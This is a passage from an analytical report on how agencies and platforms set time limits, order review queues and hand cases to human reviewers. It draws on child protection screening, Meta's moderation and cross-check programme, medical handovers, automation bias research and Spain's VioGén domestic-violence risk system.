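A default is most useful where staff would otherwise treat serious cases as routine. Allegheny's default to investigate at high scores meets that test reasonably well. Missed cases declined where it applied, and children just above the threshold had fewer injuries. It should remain a default that staff can override, because the Colorado teams could identify high-scoring children who did not need a visit.

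The default to no investigation deserves more suspicion. The county broadened it to its present form in October 2019, just after the data used by Rittenhouse and colleagues end. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied the later period and found few removals after reports that the county declined to investigate, but most of that period fell during the pandemic. An agency that wants such a default should keep it narrow. Besides the presence of a young child, a lack of records should block it, because a low score based on an empty file is a guess. The software could show "not enough information" instead of a number and leave the decision to the screener.

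Overrides that protect the child should be the easiest to make. A screener who hears something alarming in a caller's voice should be able to start an investigation without filling in a form to justify it. Closing a high-risk report can reasonably require a supervisor's approval and a sentence or two of written explanation, if this takes only minutes and the supervisor can see the score and the main facts behind it. Managers should not treat a low override rate as a sign of good work, because staff can achieve one by never disagreeing with the score.

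The default should also apply only to the decision it was designed for. A score of 19 is a reason to visit a family, but it isn't evidence that the parents did anything, and the county should not share it with investigators or courts or use it the next time it deals with the family. No agency should remove a child by default. A needless home visit usually does limited harm, but a needless removal can do lasting damage, and a model trained on past removals is particularly poorly suited to identifying which future ones are justified.

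## Setting time limits and ordering the queue

Allegheny's defaults take effect when a screener does not override them. In a queue, a default can also take effect because nobody reaches the case in time. A post from someone planning suicide goes unanswered until a moderator opens it, and a reported child stays at home until an investigator visits. The queue's operator has to decide how long cases may wait, which ones go first and what happens to those still waiting at the deadline. Most of the evidence comes from social media platforms, which run very large review queues and have had to disclose some of their delays.

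### Four clocks

Suppose a 15-year-old writes at 8 p.m. that she does not intend to be alive tomorrow. A classifier flags the post at 8:40. A moderator who cannot read Portuguese opens it at 11:40 and transfers it to a colleague who can. At 2:40 a.m. the colleague decides the girl is in immediate danger, and at 3:10 the platform's alert reaches the police.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | In this case | What shortens it |
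|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Detection | The post appears | Software or a user flags it | 40 minutes | Better classifiers, easier reporting |
| First human look | Someone or something flags it | A reviewer opens it | 3 hours | More reviewers, a better order |
| Decision | A reviewer opens it | Someone with authority decides | 3 hours | Sending it to the right reviewer first |
| Action | Someone decides | The decision takes effect | 30 minutes | Ready contacts, reviewers who can act themselves |

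The alert took seven hours and ten minutes, but a platform that published only the time until a human first looked at the case could truthfully report three hours.

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) lists four reasons why people see harmful posts. Two are delays, one in detecting a post and one in reviewing it. The other two are wrong decisions and posts that nobody ever detects. Response times measured from the moment a post is flagged leave out undetected posts, so a platform can report excellent times while missing many cases.

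Facebook's engineers used a measure that covers only the two middle clocks. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's simulator for its review queues and defines turnaround time as the time from when a job joins a queue until someone decides it. Jobs sometimes moved between queues because no available reviewer knew the right language. If the clock restarts at each transfer, both teams in the girl's case can meet a four-hour limit while she waits more than six hours for a decision.

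### Limits for child abuse reports and other urgent cases

Child protection agencies set time limits for different steps. North Carolina's limits of 24 and 72 hours are for responding to a report. California requires a social worker to visit immediately, in practice within 24 hours, or within ten days if the report is less urgent. In England, national guidance gives a social worker one working day to decide what kind of response a referral needs. If an investigation finds that a child is at risk of significant harm, the council has 15 working days from the discussion that started the investigation to hold a child protection conference, where professionals and the family consider a plan. The guidance calls for immediate action if a child needs immediate protection.

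Agencies do not always meet these time limits. The Department for Education's statistics show that English councils have held roughly four in five conferences on time in recent years. California's monitoring before the pandemic generally showed that agencies responded on time to more than nine in ten of the most urgent reports. These figures do not show which system is faster, because England's measures meetings and California's measures visits. Agencies may also disagree on whether a visit counts as a response when nobody is home.

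A compliance rate also does not measure how late the other cases are. If an agency meets its limit in 80 percent of cases, the remaining families may wait one extra day or two extra months. Managers judged only on the rate have a reason to neglect a case once it is late, since finishing it no longer improves the rate. Publishing the age of the oldest open case would counter that.

Limits elsewhere can be much shorter. Under EU law, a platform has one hour to remove terrorist content after an authority orders it to. Since May 2026, US platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request from the person shown to remove an intimate image published without consent. OpenAI aims to have people review certain safety alerts within an hour.

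A good limit depends on when the harm is likely to happen. The father of the four-month-old with the bruised cheek will collect him from day care that evening. An investigator who arrives 20 hours after the call meets North Carolina's 24-hour limit, but the boy has already spent a night at home with whoever may have hurt him. The useful deadline is pick-up time, which a hotline worker can learn by asking when the day care closes.

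### Why a queue fails suddenly

In a simple model, cases arrive at random, one team reviews them in order, and review times vary at random around an average. If λ is the average number of cases that arrive each day and μ is the number the team can review, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With 50 arrivals a day, the model gives these results.

| Daily capacity | Capacity in use | Average wait | Average number waiting | Cases that wait more than a day |
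|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 83% | 0.08 days (2 hours) | 4 | Almost none |
| 55 | 91% | 0.18 days (4.4 hours) | 9 | 0.6% |
| 52 | 96% | 0.48 days (11.5 hours) | 24 | 13% |
| 51 | 98% | 0.98 days (23.5 hours) | 49 | 36% |

Cutting capacity from 55 to 51, or 7 percent, makes the average wait more than five times as long because the team's spare capacity, μ − λ in the formula, falls from five cases a day to one. Cases arrive in bunches, and only spare capacity can clear a bunch. If 20 extra cases arrive on Monday, a team with room for five more a day clears them in about four days, while a team with room for one more needs about 20. At a capacity of 50, the team has no spare capacity and the average wait has no upper limit.

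Makhijani and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated moving one of Facebook's queues to reviewers in Texas. The extra work raised the hours needed from 1,601 to 1,653, out of 1,660 available, so the share of capacity in use rose from 96.4 to 99.6 percent. Average turnaround rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). The work increased by 3 percent and turnaround increased sevenfold, close to the eightfold increase the simple model predicts.

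Real queues are often harder to manage than the model suggests, because it assumes that cases arrive independently and that staff work around the clock. A rescue ship brings several hundred asylum applicants at once, and one television programme can prompt thousands of reports in an evening. Facebook's engineers built a simulator partly because the company's arrivals and staffing varied too much for standard formulas.

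Average waits give managers little warning. At a capacity of 55, the team is idle about 9 percent of the time and almost nobody waits a day, so a manager looking for savings may conclude that it has staff to spare. Spare capacity is a better figure to watch. It is best measured in hours of work, because ten complicated cases can take a full day, as long as 40 simple ones.

### Deciding which cases go first

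Facebook once reviewed reported posts largely in the order they arrived. By 2020 it ranked them by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm could be and how likely they were to break its rules, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). Software could remove a post automatically when it rated a violation as nearly certain. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still listed the same three factors in November 2024. It said reviewers had previously spent most of their time on users' reports, many of which were trivial or about posts that clearly broke no rule.

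Ranking can greatly shorten the wait for urgent cases while adding relatively little to the wait for the rest. If ten of the daily cases are urgent for the team with 50 arrivals and a capacity of 51, and the team always takes waiting urgent cases first, their average wait falls from 23.5 hours to about 34 minutes. The average wait for the other 40 rises only to 29 hours.

The benefit shrinks as more cases get the urgent label. If staff mark 40 of the 50 cases as urgent, those 40 wait about two days on average and the other ten wait four and a half. Ranking shifts waiting time from some cases to others without reducing the total, so a team cannot reduce the overall delay by marking every case urgent.

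Platforms also use separate queues. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a later version of Lykouris and Weng's paper on moderation, summarises Meta's practice. Each post joins a queue based on attributes such as its language and the rule it may break. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that matches the reviewer's skills and assigns the highest-value post, based on predicted views, predicted severity and review time. The reviewer can keep the post, remove it, transfer it to another queue or put it back. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* lists posts about suicide and terrorism among the most important cases because they could lead to offline harm.

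Separate queues make sense because the specialists do different jobs. A reviewer of child sexual abuse material has to preserve evidence and, in the United States, report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A reviewer who reads a threat to attack a school tomorrow needs to identify the town and contact its police. A reviewer of posts about suicide has to judge how immediate the danger is and what would help. The charity Samaritans, in *Implementing effective moderation for self-harm and suicide content*, advises platforms to use AI to rank such posts for human moderators and never to rely on it alone.

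### When reach is the wrong measure

Makhijani and colleagues tested a ranking formula for posts that might go viral:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Each p is a classifier's estimate of how likely the post is to concern a particular topic, and each w is the extra weight the platform gives that topic. The topics in the test were civic matters, health and COVID-19. A modest weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those topics, with a small loss of overall coverage.

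Suppose a platform applied this formula to posts about suicide. The 15-year-old's post is predicted to get 40 views, and a classifier gives a 95 percent probability that it concerns suicide. With a weight of 4, its priority is 40 × 0.95 × 4 = 152. An unweighted celebrity rumour with 10,000 predicted views scores 10,000. The weight for suicide would have to exceed 263 for the girl's post to come first.

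Ranking cases by reach works well when a post harms the people who see it or someone it exposes, but poorly when the person in danger is the author or when a threat arrives in a private message that only one person reads. Ranking by likelihood of violation can also miss people at risk, because a farewell to friends may break no rule. A suicide queue should rank cases by the chance that the author needs help soon, and it should have its own reviewers so that popular posts don't displace these cases.

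Even where reach is the right measure, nobody knows it in advance. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the views that a post gains while it waits as the cost of the delay. It shows that two standard ways of ordering a queue can perform well below the best achievable result when those views are hard to predict at first and become clearer over time. A platform should therefore recalculate priorities while posts wait, since a video with 30 views at noon may have 300,000 by evening.

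### Cases that never reach the front

Under strict ranking, if urgent cases take up all the reviewers' time, the others never get reviewed, which engineers call starvation. Makhijani and colleagues warn that this can easily happen when the reviewers for one queue can also work on another with higher priority.

One remedy is to reserve a share of reviewers' time for each group of queues. In a simulation with 51 queues in three groups, Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a rule that gave the middle group 40 percent of assignments and the other two groups the remaining 60 percent. When reviewers were very scarce, strict ranking prevented more harm because nearly all their effort went to the top group. With more reviewers, reserved shares prevented more harm. This was partly because the strict ranking was a bad one, which placed a group with many of the most valuable jobs last,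 and the quotas happened to reduce the effect of that error.

Ageing is another remedy, in which a case gains priority as it waits. The formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested was

priority = probability of escalation + α × commit(t)

Here commit(t) grows with the time t that a job has waited, and α sets how much waiting counts. If waiting adds 0.02 an hour, a routine job with a 0.1 probability of needing escalation will overtake a new job with a 0.9 probability after 40 hours. In the simulations, raising α reduced the number of jobs that exceeded the time limit, but the jobs most likely to need escalation waited longer.

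That trade-off is acceptable for insults and nudity, but dangerous if 40-hour-old spam can overtake a new suicide post. A platform can cap the ageing bonus, for example at 0.5, so that the old spam never scores above 0.6. But if high-scoring jobs fill every shift, the cap causes starvation again. It seems best to keep threats to life in a separate queue without ageing, reserve some reviewers for all other cases, and use ageing only to order those other cases.

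### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta's cross-check programme gave additional human review to posts that ordinary moderation had flagged for removal, to prevent mistakes. It is an unusually well-documented case of a specialist queue with too few specialists, although it mostly protected prominent users rather than vulnerable ones. The main account is the *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022 by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

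Part of the programme worked from lists of users and other entities, such as pages. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* puts their number at about 660,000 in October 2021. They included politicians, publishers, valuable advertisers and human rights defenders. Meta had a team dedicated to enrolling government officials but no comprehensive way to find the journalists and activists who most needed protection. The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42 percent of the posts reviewed through the lists.

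When moderators or software decided that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post stayed fully visible while a regional team reviewed it. If that team agreed, a more senior team reviewed it, and a few cases went on to company leaders. A post could go through up to five reviews, but the process ended and the post stayed up as soon as any reviewer found no violation. If three reviewers each wrongly clear one violating post in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, 27 percent of violating posts will stay up.

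Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Final decisions took more than five days on average. They took about 12 days for posts by users in the United States and about 17 days for posts by users in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that the posts that waited longest were of low severity, and the queue did rank suspected hate speech above spam.

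Ranking did not prevent the best-known failure. News reports in 2021, which the Board cites, said the footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The Board found it hard to understand why a queue that supposedly ranked cases by severity had not moved such a post to the front, especially from an account with more than 100 million followers.

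For other users, a second part of the programme used software to choose posts that looked like mistaken removals. Regional reviewers handled listed users' posts first and used any remaining time for the software's selections. If nobody reviewed a selected post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta applied its original decision, usually removal. Reviewers found that 70 to 80 percent of the selected posts they did review broke no rule. The expired posts may have been less likely to be mistakes, since the software ranked the likeliest mistakes first, but many of those removals were probably wrong.

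The shortage of reviewers therefore kept a listed user's post online until someone decided, however long that took, while other posts came down when time ran out. Meta told the Board that avoiding wrongful removals generally mattered more in this programme than limiting views of violating posts, because of the "perception of censorship". That preference may be defensible for a politician's speech, but it makes little sense for an intimate image.

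The Board recommended that Meta hide severe violations during review, match staff to the workload and consider reserving a share of senior reviewers' time for posts chosen by software. It also warned against shrinking the backlog by selecting fewer posts. Meta replied that it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review, and promised to set time targets and plan for surges. It did not commit to reserving reviewers' time, but said it would explore staffing every level of the programme with reviewers who could apply all its policies. It also said it would consider letting listed users' posts revert to the earlier decision when volumes spiked.

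The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says Meta reported clearing the backlog and cutting resolution time by 96 percent for 90 percent of the jobs created in the first half of 2023. That would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. The figures leave out the slowest tenth of jobs, which would include any 222-day wait. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says Meta asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users. Meta would need more reviewers to do this without creating another backlog.

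### Expedited decisions and European law

The Board can also expedite cases. A standard case can take 90 days, but an expedited decision must come within 30 days and may come within 48 hours. The Board's first expedited decisions, in December 2023, concerned two videos from the Israel–Hamas war. One showed the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza, and the other showed an Israeli woman pleading with her kidnappers. The Board ruled 12 days after it announced the cases, by which time Meta had already restored both videos with warning screens. That is quick for a considered ruling but far too slow to help anyone in immediate danger. But such a body can correct the rules that produced a mistake, in this case the lower thresholds for automatic removal that Meta had introduced after the Hamas attack of 7 October.

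The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties that apply much earlier. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. This duty covers the action clock, but the law sets no limit in hours. Because the duty starts with awareness, it does little to shorten detection. It is debatable whether a company is aware of a threat that its software has flagged but nobody has read. The duty also concerns crimes, so it does not generally cover a person who plans suicide.

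The act separately requires online platforms, except small ones, to handle users' complaints about moderation in a timely way. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them by automated means alone. Platforms must also give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities have recognised for their expertise. A child protection charity with this status can in effect move a case up the queue, but only if it knows about the case.

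### Fewer moderators and more automation

In late 2021, about 15,000 people reviewed more than 2 million pieces of content a day for Meta, or roughly 133 each. The company has since moved much of this work to software. In January 2025, it said its automated detection would focus on illegal and highly severe content, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. It would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations, so how soon it detects them now depends on when someone reports them.

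Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years. By June, language models had replaced about half of its requests for human review that year, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 summarized *Financial Times* reporting. People still usually handled appeals. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), based on the same reporting, reported that the company wanted to automate more than 90 percent of review for certain formats by the end of the year.

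Employees told the *Guardian* in November that the change had gone badly. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the *Guardian*'s report that Meta had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds that staff said the software misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found mistakes harder to fix. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and said that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10 percent more violations.

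Both accounts could be accurate. An average over all content mostly reflects common cases, so software may handle millions of scams better than people do and still misread a threat in a language with few speakers. Meta's figures also measure accuracy, not how long the remaining human queues take.

Those queues can get worse even if the agency cuts staff in proportion to the workload. Suppose software takes half of the 50 daily cases and the agency halves the team's capacity from 55 to 27.5. The team is as busy as before, but a smaller team takes longer to clear cases that arrive close together, so the average wait doubles from 4.4 hours to almost nine. The software will also have taken the easier cases. If the remaining ones take 10 percent longer on average, capacity falls to 25 a day, equal to the number that arrive, and the backlog grows without limit. An agency that automates simple cases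 should therefore measure how long the difficult ones take before it sets staffing.

### When time runs out

A case that reaches its deadline without a decision can have one of four outcomes. Release treats the case as if there were no concern, so the post stays up or the family gets no visit. Refusal applies the adverse decision without review, as Meta did when posts timed out. Interim protection limits harm while the case waits, for example by hiding an image. A higher-level alert passes the case to someone who can find a reviewer or act on it themselves.

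| Waiting case | Suitable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated adverts that software flags as spam | Refusal, with an appeal | A wrong removal is easy to reverse |
| A journalist's war photograph that looks like a mistaken removal | Release, perhaps behind a warning screen | News loses much of its value within days |
| An intimate image that the person shown has reported | Interim protection from the moment of the report | Nobody can recall the copies that viewers make |
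| A post suggesting suicide tonight | Helpline details at once, and an alert well before the deadline | Neither keeping nor deleting the post gets help to the author |
| An infant with an unexplained bruise | Alert to a supervisor who can send an investigator | Someone has to see the child |
| An asylum applicant whose vulnerability check is unfinished at the EU's seven-day screening limit | Interim protection, with staff treating the applicant as possibly vulnerable | An unfinished check is not evidence that he has no needs |

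For online content, the choice between hiding a post and leaving it visible depends on how often the first decision turns out to be right. Let r be the probability that a flagged post is really harmful, H the harm of leaving it up during the wait and C the cost of hiding a harmless one. Hiding is better when

r × H > (1 − r) × C

Reviewers cleared about 70 percent of the posts that Meta's software selected for a second look, which makes r about 0.3. Hiding such a post is justified if H is more than 2.3 times C. An intimate image easily meets that condition, while a photograph of a mastectomy scar, which moderators have mistaken for a nudity violation, probably does not. If reviewers clear 90 percent of posts, H must be more than nine times C to justify hiding one.

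The Oversight Board recommended using these clearance rates to decide what happens to posts while they wait. Meta agreed to study them but would not commit to basing current decisions on past rates, particularly where this might mean generalising about a region. Its caution is reasonable, since users in one country should not lose their posts for longer because people in neighbouring countries broke the rules. Using clearance rates by type of violation avoids most of that problem.

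Hiding a post can harm the person it is meant to protect. If a platform hides the 15-year-old's post, strangers cannot encourage her, but a friend who might have gone to her house will not see it either. Showing her a helpline takes almost no effort and can happen within seconds of the flag, before a person reviews the post. The post still needs that review because she may ignore the helpline.

An alert should go out while there is still time to act. If a home visit takes three hours to arrange and the limit is 24 hours, the alert should go out by about hour 20. Alerts also work better when reviewers have spare capacity. If 50 cases arrive each day and reviewers can handle 55, only about one case every three days waits more than a day, and a supervisor can deal with each one personally. If reviewers can handle only 51, the number waiting that long rises to 18 a day, and the supervisor will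 soon stop reading the alerts unless she has the authority to bring in more reviewers.

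## Handing the case over and giving the reviewer authority

A case can reach the front of the queue in time and still go wrong if the reviewer receives little more than a score, or sees the danger but has no power to act on it. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a medical handover as a transfer of both information and accountability. A routing system also has to transfer both.

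### What the reviewer needs to receive

Suppose the hotline worker who took the call about the four-month-old with the bruised cheek passes the case to an investigator at 2 p.m.

| Part of the handover | Too thin | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Possible abuse" | Unexplained bruise on a baby who cannot crawl |
| Original evidence | "Father evasive" | The father's words as the day-care worker remembers them, a photograph and her phone number |
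| What is unknown | Blank | Nobody has asked who looked after the boy last night or whether other children live there |
| Deadline | "24 hours" | The father collects him at 5:30 p.m. |
| Steps already taken | "Advised caller" | The day care will phone if anyone comes early; no doctor has seen the boy |
| What the person has been told | Blank | The parents do not know about the report |

"Father evasive" is the hotline worker's conclusion, and an investigator who receives only that conclusion has no basis for disagreeing with it. The same is true of a score or a machine-written summary, so the original call notes, message or transcript should be included with the referral. The row on unknowns keeps the investigator from reading a blank as a "no". The last row matters because an investigator who rings the father to arrange a visit may give him hours to prepare a story. In an asylum case, that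 row might record a promise, such as a female interpreter, that the next official would otherwise unknowingly break.

### Evidence from hospital wards

The best evidence that the format of a handover matters comes from paediatrics. I-PASS is a fixed order for handing over patients at a change of shift: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced it at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). They counted errors for six months before the change and six months after, at the same time of year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

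Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors) fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Injuries from treatment that involved no error hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no randomised control group. Every hospital got workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign along with the format, so the effect of the format alone is unknown. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and two hospitals accounted for almost two-thirds of the drop in the number of errors.

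In later studies, better handovers did not always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handover elements were still better 18 months after surgeons adopted I-PASS, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. Keeping staff to the format is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent.

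A hotline worker or a classifier hands the case to someone in a different job, often in writing, and the person concerned may be unreachable, whereas hospital doctors usually hand over in person to colleagues with similar training, with the patient nearby. Missing information probably does more damage in these handovers than in hospitals, so fixed fields seem at least as justified. The read-back also transfers well, since a specialist can reply with one line stating the problem and what she will do by when. But no comparable study has tested which fields prevent harm in asylum offices or content moderation.

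### Trusting the machine too much, or only sometimes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It includes failing to notice a problem because the software raised no alarm, and following a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges.

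Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced radiologists on many scans they could probably have read correctly alone.

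The opposite error is selective distrust, in which people reject good advice from software or accept it only when it suits them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A reviewer who remembers one absurd alert may similarly start dismissing sound ones.

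In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used three Dutch experiments to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. People in the first two experiments did not defer more to the algorithm. In the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whichever source it came from. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern, but it took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made officials more careful. The experiments suggest that deference depends on the task, the reviewer and recent experience, so an agency has to measure it among its own staff.

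### VioGén and the 95 percent

Since July 2007, Spain has used software to assess the risk of domestic violence. When a woman reports a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a standard form, and a system called VioGén adds up weighted risk factors, such as the use of weapons, extreme jealousy or the man's suicide threats. The total gives a risk level, which determines what protection the police must provide.

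*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers left the automatic risk level unchanged in 95 percent of cases and concluded that they were treating it as more than a recommendation. Both the audit and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* took the figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same number a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The Star. Either officers' behaviour has barely changed or officials were repeating an old estimate.

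A 95 percent acceptance rate is compatible with careful review, because the software may usually be right, but the outcomes are more worrying. According to Interior Ministry figures in the same investigation, about 8 percent of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score.

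The score could still be useful despite those 55 deaths. According to Eticas' table, the two lowest risk levels contained 87 percent of active cases in 2021, and they accounted for 56 percent of the deaths. On that rough comparison, a woman rated at medium risk or above was about five times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower, even though she had more police protection. But most of the killings happened at the levels with the least protection, where an officer's judgement was the main safeguard.

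Officers have sometimes wrongly lowered the algorithm's risk rating. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), a legal scholar, describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low and Civil Guard officers, without further inquiry, changed the rating to "no apreciado" (no particular risk seen). Her husband later killed her. In September 2020, Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the inadequate protection. The case is a good argument for restricting overrides that reduce protection.

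### What Spain changed

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the ministry's security department, set new rules for the updated system, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. The officer makes the final decision but can only raise the level the software assigns. The order also abolished the "no apreciado" level, acknowledging that some women with that label had suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low", which is less likely to make a judge or victim think there is no danger.

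Several provisions improve the handover. Officers must complete the first assessment before the woman leaves the police station, and they have up to 72 hours to improve it before it becomes final. They should check her account against other sources, because every factor they cannot establish weakens the assessment. The report to the court lists each factor as present, absent or not known, so a judge can see how much of a low score is due to missing answers. If the software identifies a potentially lethal case, the report includes that finding and a recommendation that the court's own experts assess the case further. The police must also tell the woman her risk level, the main reasons for it and the specific dangers she faces.

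Before transferring a case, a police unit must confirm with the receiving unit that the receiving unit will keep following the case and protecting the woman. If nobody knows where she now lives, the case stays with the unit responsible for her last known address. These rules prevent a gap in which each unit believes the other is in charge.

The order still leaves officers with a conflict of interest. A higher risk level brings compulsory protection measures and more frequent reassessment, which is due within 72 hours at extreme risk, seven days at high risk, 30 days at medium risk, and 60 or 90 days at low risk. An officer who raises a case from low to high therefore creates a weekly task for colleagues who may already be overstretched. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the software less when their workload rises. The order does require officers to alert their superiors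 and record the problem when their unit cannot provide the measures, which should discourage them from lowering their risk estimate to fit the staff available.

Specialist attention can also come late. The officer who takes the complaint makes the first assessment, and specialised police make the next one after the first court hearing, up to 15 days later for cases at medium risk or above. According to the order, the quality of the first assessment largely determines what follows.

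The reforms have not settled the dispute over the scores. In early November 2026, VioGén contained 106,992 active cases, of which 1,046, or just under 1 percent, were at high or extreme risk (Europa Press, *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). The Madrid region had asked in October for an urgent review of the algorithms because the share was so small (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). The share was similar in 2021 and lower in 2015, so the new rules did not cause it. Extreme danger may be rare among reported cases, so the small share does not prove that the scores are too low. But Eticas notes that the designers of an earlier version set the levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so Madrid has reason to ask how far the share reflects staffing rather than danger.

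The Interior Ministry is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors, after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government will have to introduce it.

### Score first, later or never

Making reviewers form their own view before they see the score can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar techniques in *To Trust or to Think*. People who had to commit to an answer before seeing the software's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so staff under time pressure may look for ways around them.

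An initial judgement can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

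When to show the reviewer the score depends on the task. Showing it first suits triage, where someone has seconds to decide which file to open and a sound score saves lives by directing attention. A specialist assessing a person is better shown the score after making an initial judgement, provided that any disagreement goes to a second reviewer, since the specialist may otherwise defend her first answer. VioGén comes close to this second arrangement because officers gather the evidence before they see the risk level. However, they do not have to write down their own estimate. Requiring one would give the ministry a record of how often officers independently rated the risk higher than the software did.

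It is best never to show the reviewer the score when the score could cause the outcome it predicts. Allegheny County hides its score from investigators for this reason. The reviewer must still learn the facts that triggered escalation. For example, an interviewer needs to know that an applicant panicked when someone locked a door, but not that he scored 0.83 for trauma.

### What makes someone a specialist

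A job title is weak evidence of expertise. Reviewers need training in the particular harm and continued supervision to maintain their skill. Michael Lamb and colleagues trained investigators to interview children about suspected abuse using a structured protocol that favours open questions. The interviews improved while the investigators received regular feedback, but their technique deteriorated within months after the feedback stopped (*Is ongoing feedback necessary to maintain the quality of investigative interviews with allegedly abused children?*, 2002). A single day of training is therefore unlikely to give a hotline worker lasting expertise.

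The definition of a specialist should also include language skills, because translation may lose the slang or irony on which the decision depends. Even a trained specialist will tend to handle cases the ordinary way if her caseload leaves only eight minutes for each.

Repeated exposure to distressing material can harm reviewers and make them worse at the job. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found that showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional strain on Google's reviewers. Reviewers need to be able to turn such a filter off, since a child protection reviewer may need to see the colour of a bruise. Rotation, counselling and limits on daily exposure also help protect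 staff, but moving people on every few weeks wastes what they have learned.

The evidence that specialists decide vulnerable people's cases better than generalists is thin. Sievers, Murphy and Miller (2003) compared about 500 sexual assault evidence kits in Colorado and found that specially trained nurses completed them more accurately than other hospital staff did, but this concerns collecting evidence rather than deciding cases. The mammography experiment shows that experienced readers resist bad advice better, but in that field a biopsy can establish the right answer, while an asylum office seldom learns whether a person it refused was telling the truth.

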